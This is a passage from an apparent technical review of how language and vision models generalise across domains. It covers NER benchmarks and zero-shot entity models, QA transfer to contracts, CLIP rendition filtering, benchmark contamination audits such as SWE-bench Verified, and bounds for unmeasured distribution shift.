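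Nandi and Agrawal (2024), in *Improving Few-Shot Cross-Domain Named Entity Recognition by Instruction Tuning*, searched for examples by comparing individual words instead of whole sentences. For a request to buy a 13-inch MacBook, a sentence search might return "I want to buy a table from store", while a word search would find "Show me a 15-inch macbook", which has a more useful example of a product. The change added about 1.2 points for both GPT-4 and a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

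Nandi and Agrawal fine-tuned Llama 2 on CoNLL-2003, mainly to teach it the task and the output format. At first it kept labelling politicians as persons, even though the prompt reserved "person" for people who were not politicians. CrossNER's BERT models and GoLLIE made the same mistake. Nandi and Agrawal reduced it by randomly removing entity types from some training prompts and shuffling the order of the rest, much as GoLLIE's developers had. The average score rose from 73.65 to 76.97, one point more than GPT-4 reached with the same retrieval method. They estimate that GPT-4 would cost about 120 times as much to run.

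These F1 scores all belong to systems that used some labelled target text:

| System | Labelled target sentences | Politics | Science | Music | Literature | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best BERT system in the CrossNER paper (2020) | 100–200 for training | 72.1 | 68.8 | 75.7 | 69.0 | 62.6 | 69.6 |
| CP-NER (2023), as given by Ashok and Lipton | 100–200 for training | 76.4 | 76.8 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
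| GPT-4, Ashok and Lipton | 2 in the prompt | 78.6 | 72.6 | 84.3 | 74.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Shiraishi and colleagues | 16–21 in the prompt, from 100–200 | 82.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4, Nandi and Agrawal | 5 in the prompt, from 450–741 | 78.6 | 74.0 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2, Nandi and Agrawal | 5 in the prompt, from 450–741 | 79.8 | 75.3 | 85.4 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 77.0 |

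The number of examples in the prompt can understate how much labelled data a method needs. Nandi and Agrawal put only five examples in each prompt, but they search for them in both the training and development sets. Repeating the experiment would require labelling 450 to 741 sentences per domain, several times as many as CP-NER trained on. Shiraishi and colleagues search only the training sets, though they used the development sets to choose the search method and the number of examples.

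GPT-4 scored only one point higher with hundreds of sentences to search than with two fixed examples. The two studies used different prompts, so the pool may help more than this gain suggests, but Ashok and Lipton's definition and list of candidates seem to make up for a lot of labelled data.

Small differences in this table aren't enough to show which system is better, because published scores for the same system can vary. Nandi and Agrawal list CP-NER's score on politics as 74.25, two points below the figure in Ashok and Lipton's paper. The prompted models also date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026, a large language model that Zhang and colleagues gave 100 labelled sentences per domain averaged 79.4.

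### Training on thousands of entity types

Another approach uses no target examples. UniversalNER (2023) had ChatGPT list the entities in varied passages and label their types, without a fixed list of types to choose from. The labels included thousands of types, from common ones like "person" to very specific ones. A smaller language model then learned from these labels to find entities of any type named in its input.

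GLiNER uses similar synthetic data to train a much smaller encoder. Instead of storing a weight vector for each training label, GLiNER computes one from the label's name. Its input is the list of type names followed by the text, and the encoder produces a vector $q_t$ for each type $t$ and a vector $h_s$ for each short stretch of text $s$. The model's estimate of the probability that $s$ is an entity of type $t$ is

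$$p(t \mid s) = \sigma(h_s \cdot q_t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Adding "enzyme" to the list is enough to get a vector for it. The probabilities for different types don't have to add up to 1, so the model can reject a phrase by giving every type a low probability.

*Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026), from October, compares six models of this general kind on CrossNER. None of the results uses labelled CrossNER sentences, either for training or in the prompt. (Whether that makes them truly zero-shot also depends on what the models saw in pretraining and in their synthetic data.) The scores are micro-F1:

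| Model | Information about each type | Politics | Science | Music | Literature | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALON | name and description | 73.0 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GLiFormer | name | 70.6 | 69.0 | 76.2 | 62.8 | 59.1 | 67.6 |
| GNER | name | 63.8 | 60.8 | 71.1 | 63.5 | 56.3 | 63.1 |
| GLiNER2 | name and description | 65.2 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 56.1 | 62.4 |
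| GoLLIE | name and description | 47.5 | 48.5 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| InstructUIE | name | 45.7 | 45.9 | 58.8 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 48.5 |

CALON, the paper's own system, averages less than two points below the best BERT system of 2020, which had 100 to 200 training sentences from each domain. It scores higher than that system on politics and AI. A user who can describe the types but has no labelled data can therefore expect about the performance that once required labelling a small training set.

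CALON's lead over GLiFormer is much less informative, because it averages 0.2 points, each model is clearly better in some domains, and only CALON received descriptions. GoLLIE may also be at a disadvantage, since its developers built it for guidelines that include example names.

For every sentence, all six models had to choose from the domain's full list of types, including types that don't occur in that sentence. Listing only the types present would give away part of the answer and prevent many false alarms.

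InstructUIE's results show how much training on data from the same source as the test set can help. The model came last on CrossNER but scored 80.9 on a set of restaurant queries, 14 points more than CALON. It had trained on the restaurant dataset's training set, and the other models had not. Averaging its two scores would mix an in-domain result with a zero-shot one.

Results on other datasets vary even more. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) tests versions of GLiNER that encode the text and the entity types separately. The largest version scored 66.5 on CoNLL-2003 without training on it, compared with more than 90 for most fine-tuned models. On ACE 2005 it scored 31.4, perhaps partly because a model given only the name "person" would miss the pronouns that ACE labels.

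The same paper attributes scores of 22% to 24% on FabNER, a manufacturing dataset, to the difficulty of the task, because larger versions of the model did little better. That doesn't follow, since a model of any size would also do badly if the type names didn't convey how the annotators used them. Training a model on FabNER itself would help separate the two explanations, as the target drop does for ordinary transfer.

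Further training can also affect zero-shot performance. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a version of GLiNER2 fine-tuned to detect unsafe content and personal data. This version averages 51.4 on CrossNER under strict scoring, 11 points below GLiNER2's result in the October comparison. Some of that difference may come from its base model, a multilingual version of GLiNER2, rather than from the fine-tuning.

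### Exact matches and matching strings

GLiNER selects stretches of the input, so a program can check their exact position. A prompted model usually writes out the names, and the program has to work out where each one appears in the text. Ashok and Lipton wrote rules for this, but they work less well when a word occurs several times in a sentence. *PrionNER* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 and other models on biomedical literature about prion diseases, also needs a fixed procedure to turn the models' answers into positions.

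Shiraishi and colleagues compare two sets of names and labels, without using positions. Suppose a sentence mentions Munich twice and Siemens once, and a model finds only Munich. If the program marks both mentions, recall by position is 2/3. With sets, Munich counts once and recall is 1/2. The choice of rule can raise or lower the score. Their program also discards any answer that isn't in the text or has an invalid label, so these mistakes don't count as false alarms.

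Neither method gives credit for a partly correct name. A relaxed rule might accept "Royal Society" where the annotators marked "Fellow of the Royal Society", so the same answers would score higher. Relaxed and strict scores therefore can't be compared, even on the same test sentences.

The most reliable comparisons are therefore between models tested in the same study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 in Nandi and Agrawal's study. Zero-shot scores measure what a user can get by naming or describing the types. Scores obtained with 100 annotated target sentences include the benefit of that annotation, so a system that scores 80 with them isn't necessarily better than one that scores 68 zero-shot.

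### Relation classification without training relations

The move to zero-shot models has also changed the relation tests. *GLiNER-Relex* (2026) presents a model that finds entities and the relations between them in one step, using descriptions of the relations. Its micro-F1 is 12.5 on FewRel and 18.1 on CrossRE. The FewRel score is hard to compare with the 93.9% that a BERT-based model had reached by 2019, because the two tasks have little in common.

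GLiNER-Relex starts from raw text, so it has to find both entities first. It then chooses from FewRel's 100 relations instead of five, without any examples, and an error at either step makes the answer wrong. Its FewRel score is also for the original Wikipedia data, not the biomedical test in FewRel 2.0. Its micro-F1 on CrossRE cannot be compared with the trained models' macro-F1.

The FewRel 2.0 scores in the tables above date from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how well a current prompted model would do. Anyone testing one would have to decide whether to reveal the relations' names, which FewRel's human readers didn't see. The name *may treat* practically explains the relation, so a prompt that included it would test how well the model applies a description instead of how well it learns from an example.

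The closest evidence on none-of-the-above (NOTA) queries comes from PromptNER, where letting GPT-4 write down a candidate and then reject it raised its average score on CrossNER by more than five points. A similar step might reduce false alarms on Few-Shot TACRED, where nearly all queries are NOTA, but this would need its own test because finding names and classifying relations are different tasks.

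### Larger models on medical papers and contracts

One might expect these difficulties to shrink as models grow. Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, found that they don't always. They presented the study at the COLING conference in January 2025. It tests models that had trained on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions on four other datasets, with no further training. F1 again measures the overlap in words:

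| Test set | Average length of the correct answer (characters) | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Wikipedia | 19 | 76.0 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| DuoRC, film plots | 14 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| COVID-QA, medical papers | 93 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| CUAD, commercial contracts | 120 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| TechQA, technical support | 157 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

On contracts and technical support, the models rank in the reverse of their order on SQuAD. RoBERTa's answers to the contract questions averaged 20 characters, about the length of a SQuAD answer, while the correct answers averaged 120. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa had adapted too closely to the short answers in its training data.

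BiDAF, the oldest and smallest of the three models, ranked first, but that ranking is misleading because its answers on contracts averaged 5,261 characters. A passage that long may well overlap with the right clause, but a lawyer would still have to search it.

The researchers also fine-tuned and tested 29 versions of BERT. Larger versions did better on SQuAD and on film plots, which come partly from Wikipedia. Results on the other test sets were mixed. Increasing BERT's layers from 12 to 24 raised F1 on SQuAD from 88.2 to 90.6 but lowered it on contracts from 4.6 to 3.6. Going from eight layers to ten lowered the score on medical papers by 2.6 points.

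Differences this small are weak evidence about the effect of model size. Another BERT in the study scored almost the same on SQuAD as the 12-layer version but reached 15.0 on contracts, so some other choice made ten times as much difference as the extra layers. The contracts are also about 60 times as long as SQuAD's passages, so poor results on them may reflect trouble with long documents as much as with legal language.

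Sengupta and colleagues also tested generative models such as Gemma and Mistral, which did poorly overall. These models answer in free text, and it is hard to extract the answer automatically, so some of the poor performance may come from the scoring.

Size has had mixed effects in other experiments too. In BOSS, the three-billion-parameter T5 beat the smaller one on two of the three OOD question-answering sets but scored 2.7 points lower on SearchQA. Among the GLiNER versions in *The Million-Label NER*, F1 on GENIA, a biomedical dataset, rose steadily from 50.1 to 60.1 as size increased. On AnatEM, which covers anatomical terms, the second-smallest version scored highest, at 43.6, while the largest scored 39.5.

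Much larger models have scored higher on cross-domain tests. With the PromptNER prompt, the average on CrossNER rose from 20 for a three-billion-parameter T5 to 39 for an 11-billion-parameter T5, 68 for GPT-3.5 and 75 for GPT-4, with gains in all five domains at each step. These models differ in training as well as size, so the gains can't all be credited to size. The COLING result rests mostly on versions of BERT, and comparing how well 12-layer and 24-layer models transfer doesn't show how the large models of 2026 would do on the same contracts.

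## What counts as out of domain for a model trained on the web?

The BERT models that did badly on commercial contracts had learned to answer questions from Wikipedia, so contracts were a new domain for them. It is harder to decide what is new to a large language model. Many contracts are on the public web, and the model's pretraining text probably includes some of them. That text may also include the test questions and their answers, because researchers usually post their datasets online. A test can therefore be cross-domain relative to the labelled training data and still contain little that is new to the model.

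### Familiar text, familiar labels and familiar items

Take a test that asks a model to find enzymes in biomedical abstracts. Pretraining could have made three different parts of it familiar:

| What is familiar | How it happens | What the score no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The domain's text | The training data include other biomedical abstracts | Whether the model can handle an unknown kind of writing |
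| The label names | Other training examples have names labelled "enzyme" | Whether the model can pick up a new category from its name |
| The test items | The training data include the test sentences, perhaps with their labels | Whether the model can do the task at all, since it may remember the answers |

Contamination means the last of these, the presence of test examples or near copies of them in the training data. If a model has seen a share $c$ of the test items, with accuracy $a_{\text{seen}}$ on those and $a_{\text{new}}$ on the rest, its score is too high by

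$$c\,(a_{\text{seen}} - a_{\text{new}}).$$

Contamination can also make the generalisation gap look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in both domains, but it has memorised 30% of the in-domain test. It scores 79% on that test, which creates a 9-point gap even though changing domain doesn't reduce its accuracy. If it has instead memorised 30% of the cross-domain test, the same 9-point increase can hide a real gap of that size.

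Even without contamination, training and test items can be so alike that the distinction hardly matters. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a language model for good answers, gave nearly the same performance whether the model trained on a benchmark's training set or directly on its test set.

### Removing a whole domain from the training data

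A direct way to measure the effect of familiar text is to train a model without it. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent with images in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They studied CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP's training pictures come from the web, where sketches and paintings are common. This may explain why CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than earlier models trained on photographs, a result that many researchers took as a sign that it generalises to new domains.

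In earlier work, CLIP still did well after researchers removed near copies of the test images from its training data, so contamination was not the main explanation for its performance. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images, about 12 million, were sketches, paintings or other renditions, so the training data still covered the test domain.

To remove the domain, the researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous and used most of them to train classifiers. They set the classifiers to 98% precision and ran them on 200 million images, which yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which mixed the two. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images:

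| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The source drop and the target drop are both about 22 points, so renditions don't seem to be inherently harder. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs alone would not have prevented it. CLIP did generalise somewhat from photographs to renditions, but far less than its usual scores imply.

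The experiment covers only images and one pair of domains. The researchers expect the same result elsewhere, but text could be harder to filter, since news articles quote contracts and novels contain letters. Filtering also requires pretraining a new model, which few groups can afford at the scale of current language models. The result is good evidence about where CLIP's ability comes from, but it applies only to the filtered model, and the ordinary CLIP still scores 40% on renditions.

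### How new are the labels in a zero-shot test?

GLiNER and similar models train on synthetic datasets with thousands of entity types, and researchers then report their scores on CrossNER and other benchmarks as zero-shot. In *FAMILIARITY*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) checked how many of the benchmark types are new to these models. They compared five automatically built training sets with seven benchmarks: CrossNER's five domains and two sets of queries about films and restaurants. Several of the training sets, including PileNER, from UniversalNER's developers, already contained more than 80% of the benchmark types.

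Golde and colleagues trained GLiNER on each set, with three runs per set. (For AskNews they followed its developers and continued from the model trained on NuNER.)

| Training set | Entity types | Average F1 on the seven benchmarks | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 500 | 28.7 | 0.563 |
| LitSet | 242,900 | 38.0 | 0.695 |
| NuNER | 192,100 | 55.1 | 0.893 |
| PileNER | 12,600 | 56.8 | 0.887 |
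| AskNews | 12,600 | 58.5 | 0.899 |

The models generally did better on types they had trained on than on types they hadn't. Among the trained types, F1 was 4 to 8 points higher for each tenfold increase in the number of examples.

Counting shared labels is a crude measure of overlap because it treats "corporation" and "organisation" as unrelated and gives a type with two training examples the same weight as one with 10,000. LitSet contains more than 80% of the benchmark types, yet the model trained on it scored only 38.0. The last column of the table shows Familiarity, the researchers' alternative metric, which accounts for both similarity and frequency.

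#### Computing Familiarity

A language model first turns each label name into a vector. The similarity of two labels is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with negative values set to 0. For one test type $t$, the researchers list its similarity to the label of every annotated name in the training set, so a training type with 300 examples contributes 300 copies of the same number. They sort the list from highest to lowest, keep the first $K = 1{,}000$ values $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_K$, and take an average that gives most weight to the top of the list:

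$$\text{Familiarity}(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k / k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} 1/k}.$$

The figure for a whole benchmark is the mean over its types.

A small invented case with $K = 4$ shows the effect of frequency. The test type is "musical artist". The training set has one example of "musician" (similarity 0.9), two of "person" (0.6) and many of "city" (0.1). The four highest values are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so

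$$\text{Familiarity} = \frac{0.9 + \frac{0.6}{2} + \frac{0.6}{3} + \frac{0.1}{4}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}} = \frac{1.425}{2.083} \approx 0.68.$$

With four examples of "musician" it would be 0.90, and with none it would be 0.46.

At the actual setting of $K = 1{,}000$, the first hundred examples carry 69% of the weight. A test type whose exact name has 100 training examples therefore gets a familiarity of at least 0.69, even if nothing else in the data resembles it. Familiarity reaches its maximum of 1 at a thousand exact matches, although the researchers' results suggest that F1 keeps rising beyond that.

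#### Scores with less overlap

Golde and colleagues then retrained GLiNER on small subsets of NuNER and PileNER, choosing training types by how much they resembled the benchmark types. They ranked the types in two ways. One used a type's highest similarity to any benchmark type. The other used entropy, which is low when a type resembles one or a few benchmark types much more than the rest. These are the F1 scores, with Familiarity in brackets:

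| Training set and ranking | Most similar types | Middle of the ranking | Least similar types |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuNER, entropy | 45.8 (0.81) | 33.6 (0.63) | 28.0 (0.53) |
| NuNER, highest similarity | 42.5 (0.87) | 30.9 (0.64) | 23.7 (0.36) |
| PileNER, entropy | 45.8 (0.88) | 30.8 (0.53) | 33.3 (0.60) |
| PileNER, highest similarity | 43.5 (0.90) | 26.2 (0.55) | 29.8 (0.39) |

F1 was 12 to 19 points lower with the least similar types than with the most similar ones. (The paper's text lists the 17.8-point drop under PileNER, but its table lists it under NuNER.) Even with the least similar types, F1 was still 24 to 33, so some of what GLiNER learns carries over to labels unlike those it trained on.

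On PileNER, the least similar types gave better results than the middle ones, which is odd if similarity matters. This may be because the least similar group covered about 5% of PileNER's types and the middle group about 1%, so the model saw a wider range of labels with the least similar group. The most similar group might have a separate advantage, because common types like "person" tend to be in the benchmarks and to have many examples.

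Familiarity also predicts F1 only weakly for individual types. Its correlation with F1 across the benchmark types was between 0.30 and 0.52, depending on the training set, so it accounts for roughly 9% to 27% of the variation. This is partly because it compares the types' names and not how annotators used them. "Person" in a news dataset and "person" in CrossNER's music domain match exactly, although the music annotators used the label only for people who aren't musicians.

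The metric also leaves out pretraining, as Golde and colleagues acknowledge. GLiNER's encoder was pretrained on ordinary text that mentions enzymes, whether or not anyone labelled them. Comparing training labels could not establish that a common word like "politician" is new to GPT-4 or a later model. The scores can still be useful to someone who wants to extract politicians, but they are poor evidence that the model would do as well on a category its developers hadn't thought of.

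### SWE-bench Verified and the problem of known answers

The best-documented recent case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and has to write a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after engineers had reviewed the problems, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score.

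To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 knew each problem and its official solution, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it could only have learned in training. Further models judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the strongest cases. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

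OpenAI doesn't say what share of the 500 problems the models had seen or how much this raised their scores. But another part of the audit suggests how much having seen a problem could matter. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the description never mentions. One problem's tests import a function called *get_annotation*, so a working solution fails if it gives that function another name.

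The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved only the other problems would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, equivalent to 6.2 points. The best score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. These two figures are close by coincidence, but they show that progress near the top of the scale was so small that memorised details could account for it.

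It isn't always clear whether a model is drawing on a benchmark problem it has seen or only on public text related to it. On one Django problem, the tests require a parameter called *edit_only* that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and the model used this to guess what the hidden tests would check. A human programmer who reads release notes might also know about the parameter. The model may never have seen the benchmark's version of the problem, but the effect on its score is the same as if it had.

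Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it showed fewer and milder signs of contamination under the same method. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Replacing the items therefore reduced contamination but still left broken tasks, and both affect the score.

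### Three ways to get new test items

Filtering the training data makes a domain unfamiliar, but it requires a new model. The alternatives keep the model and change the test:

| Design | Are the test items new? | Is the kind of text new? |
|---|---|---|
| Text written after the model's training cut-off | Yes, until a later model trains on it | Usually not |
| Private items | Yes, unless they leak | Only if the authors make it so |
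| Variations of a simple problem | Yes, but the model may know the original | No |

#### Text from after the cut-off

Liu and Ritter tested how well RoBERTa tagged Reuters articles from December 2020. Its pretraining text ended in 2019, so it could not have memorised them. It still did slightly better on them than on the 1996 articles, which is good evidence that its ability to tag news did not depend on having seen the test articles.

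The new articles still came from Reuters, though, and pretraining data includes a lot of news, so testing on later articles doesn't test a new domain. Time also changes what people write about, so a lower score on recent text could reflect new names and topics instead of the absence of contamination. Each such test also becomes outdated when developers train the next model on more recent data.

#### Private items

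Another option is to write new test items privately instead of taking them from public sources. In GDPVal, which OpenAI presents as an example for future work, experts write tasks from their own fields this way, and trained reviewers grade the answers as a whole. Private writing makes it less likely that a model has seen the solutions, and human grading avoids rigid automatic tests, but OpenAI describes the approach as resource-intensive.

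Keeping test items secret also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could check the faulty SWE-bench problems because they were public, while users of a private test have to trust its owner. The owner also can't keep items entirely private when testing a model that runs on another company's servers, since each question has to be sent there.

#### Variations of a simple problem

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a question that most adults can answer: if Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, how many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is $M + 1$, because Alice is also his sister. Changing the numbers gives a new question of equal difficulty, so a model that has understood the problem should do about equally well on every version.

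*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) extended the study to reasoning models and new versions of the problem. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. With 60 trials for each version, chance can't explain a difference that large. Averaged over all the versions, GPT-4 was right 48% of the time and GPT-4o 59%, while many other models were close to zero.

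The researchers also changed the question to "How many girls are there in total?", which has the same answer. Models that had failed the original did well on this one, which shows that they could add the numbers and work out that Alice is a girl.

High scores on difficult benchmarks didn't guarantee success on these problems. The next table compares MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with a version about friends instead of siblings:

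| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Friends version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |

Events in 2024 suggest that contamination can hide this weakness. Nezhurina and colleagues published the original problem in May, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The model solved the original almost every time, but did much worse on a similar problem about Alice and Bob that was not public before the model's release. To see whether training on the original could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. Llama's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still failed on the Alice and Bob problem.

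The fine-tuning shows only that contamination could have caused Claude's results. A month is a short time for a new problem to get into a model's training data, and the problem about Alice and Bob may have been harder for Claude. Two of the four basic versions also mention the sisters before the brothers, so the versions differ in more than their numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues regard the small variety of problems as a key limitation. The scores here are for models from early 2025 or before, so they don't describe current ones.

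The same approach works on existing benchmarks. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues changed the length of the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model, rose from 60 to 89 with one change and fell to 36 with another. A model that prefers long answers scores higher when the long option is correct and lower when it is wrong. This preference is the kind of shortcut that HANS tests for, and it can't be detected from an ordinary MMLU score.

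### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 combines unpublished items with tasks meant to be unlike anything in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people can solve all of its interactive environments, while the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released.

The gap narrowed quickly. In the foundation's later reports, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The September score was obtained with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the tasks, and is the one to compare with other models' scores. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Some of what looks like a model's limit can therefore come from the software around it.

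The language models tested in March couldn't cope with unfamiliar tasks, but that finding was out of date within six months. The new scores don't show why models improved. Developers may have built more general models, or they may have trained them on many similar environments, in which case the test items would be new but of a familiar kind.

### Allowing for differences that nobody has measured

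When the target domain has no labels, researchers sometimes estimate performance there by reweighting the labelled source examples, giving more weight to those similar to texts that are common in the target domain. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this corrects only for differences a model can represent. It misses variables that are not in the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, and variables that are in the text but missing from the vector that represents it. If such a variable differs between the domains and affects the error rate, the estimate is biased.

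They derive a limit on how large the bias can be. With $\hat{L}$ for the reweighted estimate of the loss, the worst case is

$$L_{\text{worst}} = \hat{L} + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

Two of these quantities come from the data. $\sigma$ measures how badly the observed variables predict the model's errors, and $\nu$ is larger when the weights are more uneven. The others describe the omitted variables. $C_Y$ is how much they would help to predict the errors, $C_D$ is how much they would change the weights, and $\rho$ is how closely those two effects are correlated.

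Suppose the estimated error rate is 20%, $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $\nu$ is 1.2. The worst-case error rate is then 22.9% if the product $\rho C_Y C_D$ is 0.06, and 58.4% if it is 0.8. This range is realistic because, when Lin and colleagues used the bound to train models, an assumed strength of about 0.06 worked best on a hate speech dataset and about 0.8 on an emotion dataset.

They also tried the method on GPT-4.1. The source was the competition problems in MATH, which they expected the model to have seen in training, and the target was altered versions of those problems. Some alterations were superficial, such as new numbers, while others made the problem need a different solution. The reweighted estimate was too optimistic for both kinds, but it was closer for the superficial ones. Raising the assumed strength of the omitted variables eventually brought the worst-case estimate into line with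 the true score.

Contamination may explain some of that optimism. A model that has memorised the source problems gets them right however they are weighted, so reweighting can't reveal the errors it would make on new problems.

The main difficulty is choosing the strength without knowing the true score. Lin and colleagues suggest removing some known variables, measuring how much difference that makes, and assuming the unknown ones matter about as much. This is a sensible starting point, but an unknown variable could matter more than the ones removed. The method also assumes that any text that could occur in the target domain could occur in the source domain too. That is plausible for two versions of a maths problem, but much less so for Reuters articles and biomedical abstracts.
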